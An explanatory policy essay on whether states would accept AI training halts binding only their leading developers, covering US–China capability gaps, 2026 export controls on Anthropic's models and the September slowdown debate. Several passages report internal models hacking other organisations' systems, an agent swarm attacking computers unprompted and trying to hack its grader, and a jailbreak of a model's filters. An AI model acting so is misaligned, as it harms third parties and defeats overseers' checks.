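# Whether governments would accept AI training halts that bind only their own leading developers

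## What a halt on one developer is and what it costs its country

A developer-specific halt is a proposed rule for artificial intelligence (AI) that would make a company stop training stronger models once one of its own models shows an agreed level of dangerous ability. Companies with weaker models could carry on. The rule is attractive as a safety measure because it would apply to whichever company is nearest the danger. But it is diplomatically awkward, because that company is likely to be some country's leading developer, and its foreign rivals would spend the halt catching up. Whether the United States, China or another state would accept such a rule depends largely on how much of its lead it would be giving up.

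Slowing AI down became a mainstream idea inside the industry in the summer of 2026. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for a slowdown. The signatories also said that competition kept any single company from slowing down alone, a problem that countries largely share.

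### Training, triggers and scope

Frontier training means making a model more capable than those that already exist. The developer uses thousands of specialised chips to run text, code and practice tasks through a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An algorithm gradually changes the weights so that the network gives better answers. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, so developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it. A halt on training would not stop the company from running its finished models for paying customers.

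A capability trigger is the measured level of dangerous ability that sets off the restriction. One ability that testers already measure is attacking computers. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. As they report in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best models.

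On those numbers, which developers must halt depends on how the trigger is drafted. A trigger set at "completes the network attack at least once" would have applied to Kimi K3 and its American competitors, while one set at success in half of all attempts would have applied only to the best American models and left Moonshot free to train.

Under a worldwide halt, by contrast, every frontier developer in every country stops once any one model crosses the trigger. The most detailed draft with that reach, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has no trigger. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. These limits would bind every developer from the day they took effect, whatever its models could do. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese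 model from early 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit to train. Scher and colleagues want the limits to apply worldwide because they expect a partial halt to fail. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause.

### Who leads, and by how much

Three American companies lead in AI. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62, according to the Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") (祁, 2026). The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth.

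China's leading developer changes more often than America's. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model in the spring of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had passed it by June, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading labs with a changing group of dozens in China.

A halt gives up months of a country's lead, but gaps in index scores do not convert neatly into months. The usual method is to find when the frontier first reached the score of the follower's best model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3, using an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4.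 The comparison covers only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of the company's Mythos Preview model about six weeks before the company announced it.

In the spring, the US government's own testers at CAISI estimated a much longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Their method, borrowed from school testing, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI estimated the abilities from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks, then compared the American and Chinese trends. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's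 figure is more believable because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers could not have prepared for.

The gap also depends on which ability is measured. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability, a gap of six months, and one from February 2026 in cyberattack ability, a gap of four months. A state considering a halt would need to know the gap on the scale used to trigger the halt.

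Other estimates mostly fall inside this range. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Decoder reports that UK AISI put models with downloadable weights four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. For Kimi K3 alone, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) computes a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index and under two on Artificial Analysis's, which at the time relied heavily on short coding and agent tasks. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October, and 祁 reports that one Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the old version. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but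 this cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise.

Three to eight months is a fair summary. The longer figures come from tests that are harder to prepare for, but also from older models.

All of these look backward, but a government considering a halt needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* forecast in July that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, after about 8.6 months, with a range of roughly seven to 10.6. One such gap has since closed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it on Raschka's index by November 4. If every American developer had stopped at the level of Fable 5 and Moonshot had kept its pace, the American lead would have disappeared in under five months.

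### Two rules that look alike

People use "a halt on the developer that crosses the line" for two different arrangements. A *shared rule* binds every developer in every relevant country, but each stops only when its own model crosses the trigger. Under a *one-state rule*, only one state has accepted the obligation, so its developers must stop at the trigger while foreign developers (unbound rivals) can continue past it.

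A little arithmetic separates them. Let the lead be *G* months and the halt *H* months. Let *r* be the rival's progress during the halt, counted in months of frontier progress per calendar month, so that *r* = 1 means the rival covers in a month what the leader used to cover in a month. The lead at the end is then

*G* − *rH*

and the rival draws level after *G*/*r* months.

If the lead is six months, the halt lasts nine months and *r* = 1, the rival draws level at the end of the sixth month under either rule. Under the shared rule, the rival's model has then crossed the trigger too, so the rival also stops and the two stay level for the last three months. The formula no longer applies under this rule after month six, because the lead cannot fall below zero. Under the one-state rule, the rival keeps training and is three months ahead when the halt ends (6 − 9 = −3).

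So on these assumptions, the most a country can lose under a shared rule is the lead it had, and it may lose less. If each developer must halt for nine months from the date it crosses the threshold, the leader resumes in month nine and the rival in month 15, by which time the leader has regained its six-month lead. If the halt ends for everyone on the same date, both restart level and the leader has lost its whole lead. A treaty could easily leave unclear which of these rules applies.

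In practice, AI capability rises in jumps as new models arrive, so a rival just under the trigger could start one large training run, finish well above the level at which the leader stopped, and halt only then. The shared rule also protects the leader only if the rival does stop. If nobody can check that, the leading country is in the same position as if the rule bound it alone. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, doubts that Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it.

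### Why the rival might slow down

The value *r* = 1 assumes that the rival's progress does not depend on the leader's, which is doubtful for Chinese developers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which depends on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, bought training environments and, above all, distillation.

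Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 accounts, to teams linked to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. 祁 notes that this is Anthropic's own attribution, that the companies have not publicly confirmed all the details, and that nobody can yet measure how much distillation helped. The Chinese companies have reason to want the help, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

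A halted leader stops producing better models for its rivals to learn from. *America First*, a commentary on Kimi K3, concludes that pacing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too. The effect would probably come late, because the leader's existing models would stay on sale and the rival could keep learning from them until it had nearly caught up. After that, it would have to advance without their help. In the example, a rival that moves at *r* = 1 for six months and at half that speed afterwards ends up a month and a half ahead under a one-state rule, instead of three months.

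The slowdown could be smaller than this for several reasons. Chinese developers have invented techniques that American ones now use. Their scores on the Artificial Analysis index rose faster than American scores from the autumn of 2025, although distillation may explain part of that. Models also increasingly help to build their successors. The evaluation group METR, as 祁 reports, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. A rival that reached the leader's level would gain the same kind of help, and *r* could rise.

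The table shows the lead remaining after a nine-month halt under a one-state rule, for three estimates of the starting lead and two constant values of *r*. A minus sign means the rival is ahead.

| Lead at the start | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | −6 months | −1.5 months |
| 6 months (Scher and colleagues) | −3 months | +1.5 months |
| 8 months (CAISI, spring 2026) | −1 month | +3.5 months |

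The rival ends the halt ahead on every estimate of the gap if it keeps working at full speed, but if it works at half speed, the outcome depends on which estimate is used. Governments will tend to believe the estimate that suits them.

### A company's lead and its country's lead

The arithmetic so far has assumed one developer per country, but the United States has three within three index points of one another. If Anthropic alone had to stop, OpenAI or Google might overtake it within weeks. Anthropic would lose customers and standing that it might never recover, but the country's position might hardly change.

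Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of Moonshot and one month ahead of OpenAI, so OpenAI is five months ahead of Moonshot. If Anthropic stops for nine months while the other two continue at the normal pace, OpenAI will still be five months ahead of Moonshot. The American lead will have shrunk by one month, from six to five, and OpenAI will have replaced Anthropic as the leading developer.

That result holds only if OpenAI is allowed to pass the level at which Anthropic stopped. It could do so if the order named Anthropic alone, or if the trigger measured an ability in which OpenAI's model was weaker. Under an ordinary capability trigger, OpenAI would reach the same level a month later and stop as well, and Google would follow. With all three stopped, Moonshot would narrow the American lead just as it would if the country had only one company.

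The same holds in China, where DeepSeek or Z.ai could take over from Moonshot if it were halted. A company and its government may therefore judge the same rule very differently. The company considers every competitor, including domestic ones, while the government is more likely to consider the national lead. American officials raised the fear of losing that lead when they answered a call for a slowdown in September 2026.

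### Who would have to agree

In the United States the president negotiates a treaty, and two-thirds of the senators present must vote for it before it can be ratified. That threshold is high enough that the scope of a halt affects its chances. Congress might also have to pass a law letting an agency stop a private company's training run. A president can make a political commitment without the Senate, but the next president can drop it. In China the Communist Party's leadership would make the real decision, although formally the State Council concludes treaties and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The halted company has no formal vote in either country, but it can lobby the people who do.

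## American restrictions on American models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the country's three leading developers. It acted without a treaty or a new law, and it asked China for nothing in return. This is the closest thing in AI so far to a developer-specific halt, but both companies remained free to train their next models.

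### The order of June 2

The Trump administration came to office opposed to federal AI rules, and Trump balked at the first one that officials drafted for the strongest models. The officials wanted developers to give the government early access to these models, and Trump was due to sign an executive order to that effect on May 21. He postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, links his change of mind to calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, Trump said he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership.

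The executive order signed on June 2 was milder than the May draft, which would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can attack computers and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could use the framework to find out whether a model was covered, give the government early access, and choose with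 officials which outside organisations would get the model first.

The NSA's threshold is secret and based on a model's capabilities. When a model crosses it, the developer is only invited to let the government examine the model. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. Developing a model includes training it, so an agency could not rely on this order to stop a training run.

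### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later the government used a much older power. Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from general release in April because of its hacking ability, and instead gave it to selected companies to repair their own software. The government approved 111 further organisations. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out. A source close to Anthropic told them that the company had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

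On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra filters to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way past some of Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11 and said the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). So the pressure came from American companies and an American intelligence agency, and as far as the reporting shows, no foreign government was involved.

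By Anthropic's account, officials telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models offline. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and that the administration then acted reluctantly. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

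Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported the models anywhere in the world or gave any foreign national access to them. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

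Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also gave that risk as his reason, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

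Lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. The Commerce Department had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it control such use. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the directive down. On June 18 members of the House asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The government can use such a power quickly, but a long halt would have to withstand months of litigation,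 and controls with this legal basis might not survive it.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Its later tests partly supported this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had obtained working attack code for a single software flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the government had not restricted.

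Anthropic's testing does not settle whether officials were wrong to worry, because it covered what the jailbreak had exposed, while officials also had to consider what someone might extract from the model if more of its filters failed. One official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration. This was an informal capability threshold, and only Anthropic had crossed it on the day officials applied it.

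The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign employees, while keeping the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about 18 days offline.

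### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this limit. The company had shared the partners' names with officials. The government did not use any legal power to restrict the release.

The reason was again hacking ability. Officials had decided that GPT-5.6's capabilities resembled those that had prompted the action against Anthropic, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's own tests put the model below the company's highest risk level. It found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

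OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. It accepted the delay as the surest route to a wider release within weeks. CAISI examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the general release on July 7 and released the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

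It is unclear whether OpenAI could have refused. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that a White House official said "No such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the June order's ban on compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products in one evening. A week after the release, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. Someone familiar with the Anthropic case had already called the result a de facto licensing regime.

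Officials had extended the restraint on Anthropic to OpenAI within two weeks, much as an ordinary capability trigger would have done, but they applied the standard by telephone and letter and never published it.

### A framework without Chinese models

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Officials previewed it for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The same people said "state-of-the-art" was not clearly defined. On any ordinary meaning of the phrase, though, the framework applies only to companies at or near the front, so one that trails by six months is outside it.

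Chinese developers are mostly outside Trump's AI framework, partly because it excludes open-weight models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. The owner of a closed model can withdraw it because it runs on the owner's computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework disclaims any restriction on open-weight models after release. The framework also depends on companies wanting Washington's approval, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that."

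By its terms, the exemption covers any company that publishes its weights, including American ones. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the restrictions to open-weight models. The administration also reportedly considered acting against Chinese open models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the administration had not done so by September, after strong opposition from American technology companies. It concludes that Chinese models faced far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones did.

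American companies influenced both sides of this imbalance. Several urged officials to act against a domestic competitor's model, and others helped keep Chinese models available. If a proposed halt bound only Anthropic, its American competitors might well support it.

The framework also applies late in a model's development. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). By then, the developer has finished most of the training that a halt would be meant to prevent.

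### The July training pauses

In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Both companies chose to pause training on their new models that summer and largely restarted it after strengthening their internal safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress.

The Center does not give dates for either pause. It published its account in September, when most of the training had resumed, so neither pause is likely to have lasted much more than two months, and either could have been far shorter. It mentions no official who ordered, welcomed or opposed the pauses, and no other developer that stopped. Moonshot, at least, remained active, releasing Kimi K3 the same month. The pauses did not end the United States' lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both still ahead of every Chinese developer in December.

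The Center also says that neither company instituted a "formal pause". This probably means that they stopped to fix a security problem but never committed to slowing down. OpenAI gave a still narrower account. It told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted access to the research prototype involved, and that it had never intended to release it.

OpenAI has a written rule that resembles a developer-specific halt. In its safety policy, it pledged to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached that level, and by the end of the month OpenAI had not said whether it agreed. A company that judges whether it has reached its own threshold can also decide when to resume. The July pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt training and recover, but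 they show little about what a government would impose.

### From a release restriction to a training halt

The June restrictions are better evidence about governments, because the fear of falling behind China did not prevent them, at least for a short time. Critics warned at the time that the controls would help China, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift them, but he kept them in place for another two weeks. The cost to Anthropic was also plain, since the company was then worth $965 billion on paper and was preparing to go public.

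In its account of the summer, the Center for American Progress describes a government with a clear bias against regulation that still built a secret licensing system within months. It argues that this willingness to act could open the way to talks with Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar change more cautiously, arguing that Washington has begun to treat some models less like commercial software and more like strategic technology, which could eventually inform agreements with China on reducing risk.

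Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, gives reasons to doubt that such willingness would carry over to training. He considers rules on how people use AI workable, but he expects states to resist rules on developing stronger systems. In his view, a state that accepts binding limits while its adversaries continue is accepting a strategic disadvantage. He also says the administration has mostly resisted even voluntary oversight, though he grants that the framework in its June order keeps some precaution.

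The size of the national lead supports Koonin's distinction. Even if every American developer had stopped training for eighteen days, or about 0.6 months, while Chinese companies advanced at full speed, a three-month lead would have shrunk only to 2.4 months and an eight-month lead to 7.4. The actual loss was smaller, since the controls did not cover training and applied to only one of three companies. They may have slowed Anthropic's research a little, because many of its foreign-born staff could not use models they needed for their work for two weeks. Under the same assumptions, a nine-month training halt would eliminate even an eight-month lead.

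Lutnick said he wanted to keep a powerful American model away from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, and a government can want that because it values its lead. Taking the model offline also denied foreign developers the chance to learn from its answers. A training halt would instead give rivals time to catch up. The Asia Society notes that the controls did carry one competitive risk, because foreign companies that had seen an American model go offline overnight had a reason to consider Chinese open-weight models, which Washington could not switch off.

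The government may also have found Anthropic unusually easy to restrict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute had any connection with the export controls. The government also restrained OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms, which suggests that the dispute was not the whole explanation. But it only made a request of OpenAI, whereas it threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, and a government might be gentler still with a company it regarded as its national champion.

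The restrictions differed from an international halt mainly in who could end them. Lutnick imposed and loosened the controls by letter, then announced their withdrawal in a post on X. If Moonshot had released a model as strong as Fable 5 in the meantime, he could have lifted them the same day. Under an international rule, the United States might need approval from a foreign inspector or a vote of other states before Anthropic could resume, and China would have a say in how long an American company stayed idle. Washington gave nobody abroad that power in June, and China's state broadcaster soon asked for proof that American rules bound American companies at all.

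## Washington's answer to the September 2026 call for a slowdown

In September the heads of several leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown in their own industry, a less drastic limit than a halt. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there. By late November his administration had obtained a voluntary accord from the companies and agreed on a dialogue with Beijing, but neither committed anyone to slowing down.

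### What the companies asked for

By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026), both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quote its request for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Singer takes this to mean verification tools, which would let a company prove to distrustful competitors that it was keeping its word.

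Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller plan on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei grants that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

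Amodei's plan has three steps. In one, which he calls embedded evaluators, each frontier company would let a team of outsiders work inside it with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

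Democratic coordination would cover frontier companies in democratic countries, in practice mainly American ones. They would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. They would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally risky.

Only the last step, global coordination, depends on China. In that step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify the other side's compliance. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps in order.

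He also says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

A developer-specific halt would stop one company, while the proposed slowdown would make every American frontier company go slower without stopping, possibly for years. Slowing them all could shrink the country's lead more than stopping one company for a few months while its domestic competitors carried on. So a government that refuses to slow the whole industry might still stop a single company for a short time, as Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's releases in June suggest.

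Amodei's competitors were surprisingly receptive. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all use, dismissed the risks as overblown. The supporters had not agreed on what slowing down would mean. Leicht lists some possible standards, which could refer to models' abilities, the use of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones.

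In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. Companies would assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the last principle is pacing itself. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls.

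| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it needs from Washington | Does it depend on China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise; other companies if governments require it | Nothing for Anthropic, a rule for the others | No |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Legal cover and support | No |
| Global coordination | The states that agree, and their developers | Negotiation and a way to check compliance | Yes |
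| The five principles | Frontier developers under American law | An act of Congress | No, Congress could act alone |

Washington could therefore have granted most of what Amodei asked for without consulting Beijing, but Trump and his officials answered mainly by talking about China.

### The administration's replies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been warning against falling behind since the spring. On May 14, during Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why China wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At the time, US export controls were keeping Anthropic's best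 public model offline.

Bessent had put the point more strongly a few days before Amodei's essay, saying at an event that if the Chinese pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

Trump first answered on September 13, at a golf tournament at his resort in Ireland. When a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he accepted the need for some regulation without saying what it should contain, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The next day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the fears a hoax.

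David Sacks, who had shaped much of the administration's AI policy, argued more carefully on X on September 13. Garekar reports that he told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them and said he would support them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors, and pointed out that they would face enormous liability if one of their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

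Sacks is right that a company may slow down on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic had both interrupted training that summer without asking anyone. But Amodei argued that one company's restraint would not be enough while others carried on. To slow down together, the companies might need the permission that Sacks told them to stop asking for. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to block such an agreement.

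Xi came to Washington later that month for a three-day summit. As it ended on September 26, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also rejected working with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI.

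In statements issued the same day, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump had recently decided that the government should call AI in general "super intelligence", so the title does not mean that the two sides planned to negotiate about machines more capable than people.

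Trump answered the companies on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei signed but called the accord only a start. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

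Amodei had therefore got a voluntary version of embedded evaluators, the step that barely reduces the national lead, because evaluators can read a company's records without delaying its next model. Trump made no concession on democratic coordination, which would have slowed American companies down.

On October 3 Bessent called the administration's position "safe acceleration". Asked about executives who warned that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) also reports that he reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) describes him criticising AI "alarmism" in the same period while calling for safe development and more cooperation with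 China. So Bessent accepted that a company could slow down by its own decision and at its own expense, but he objected to a slowdown that the government would have to organise.

The talks with China continued on that basis. On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this limits what either country may train, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

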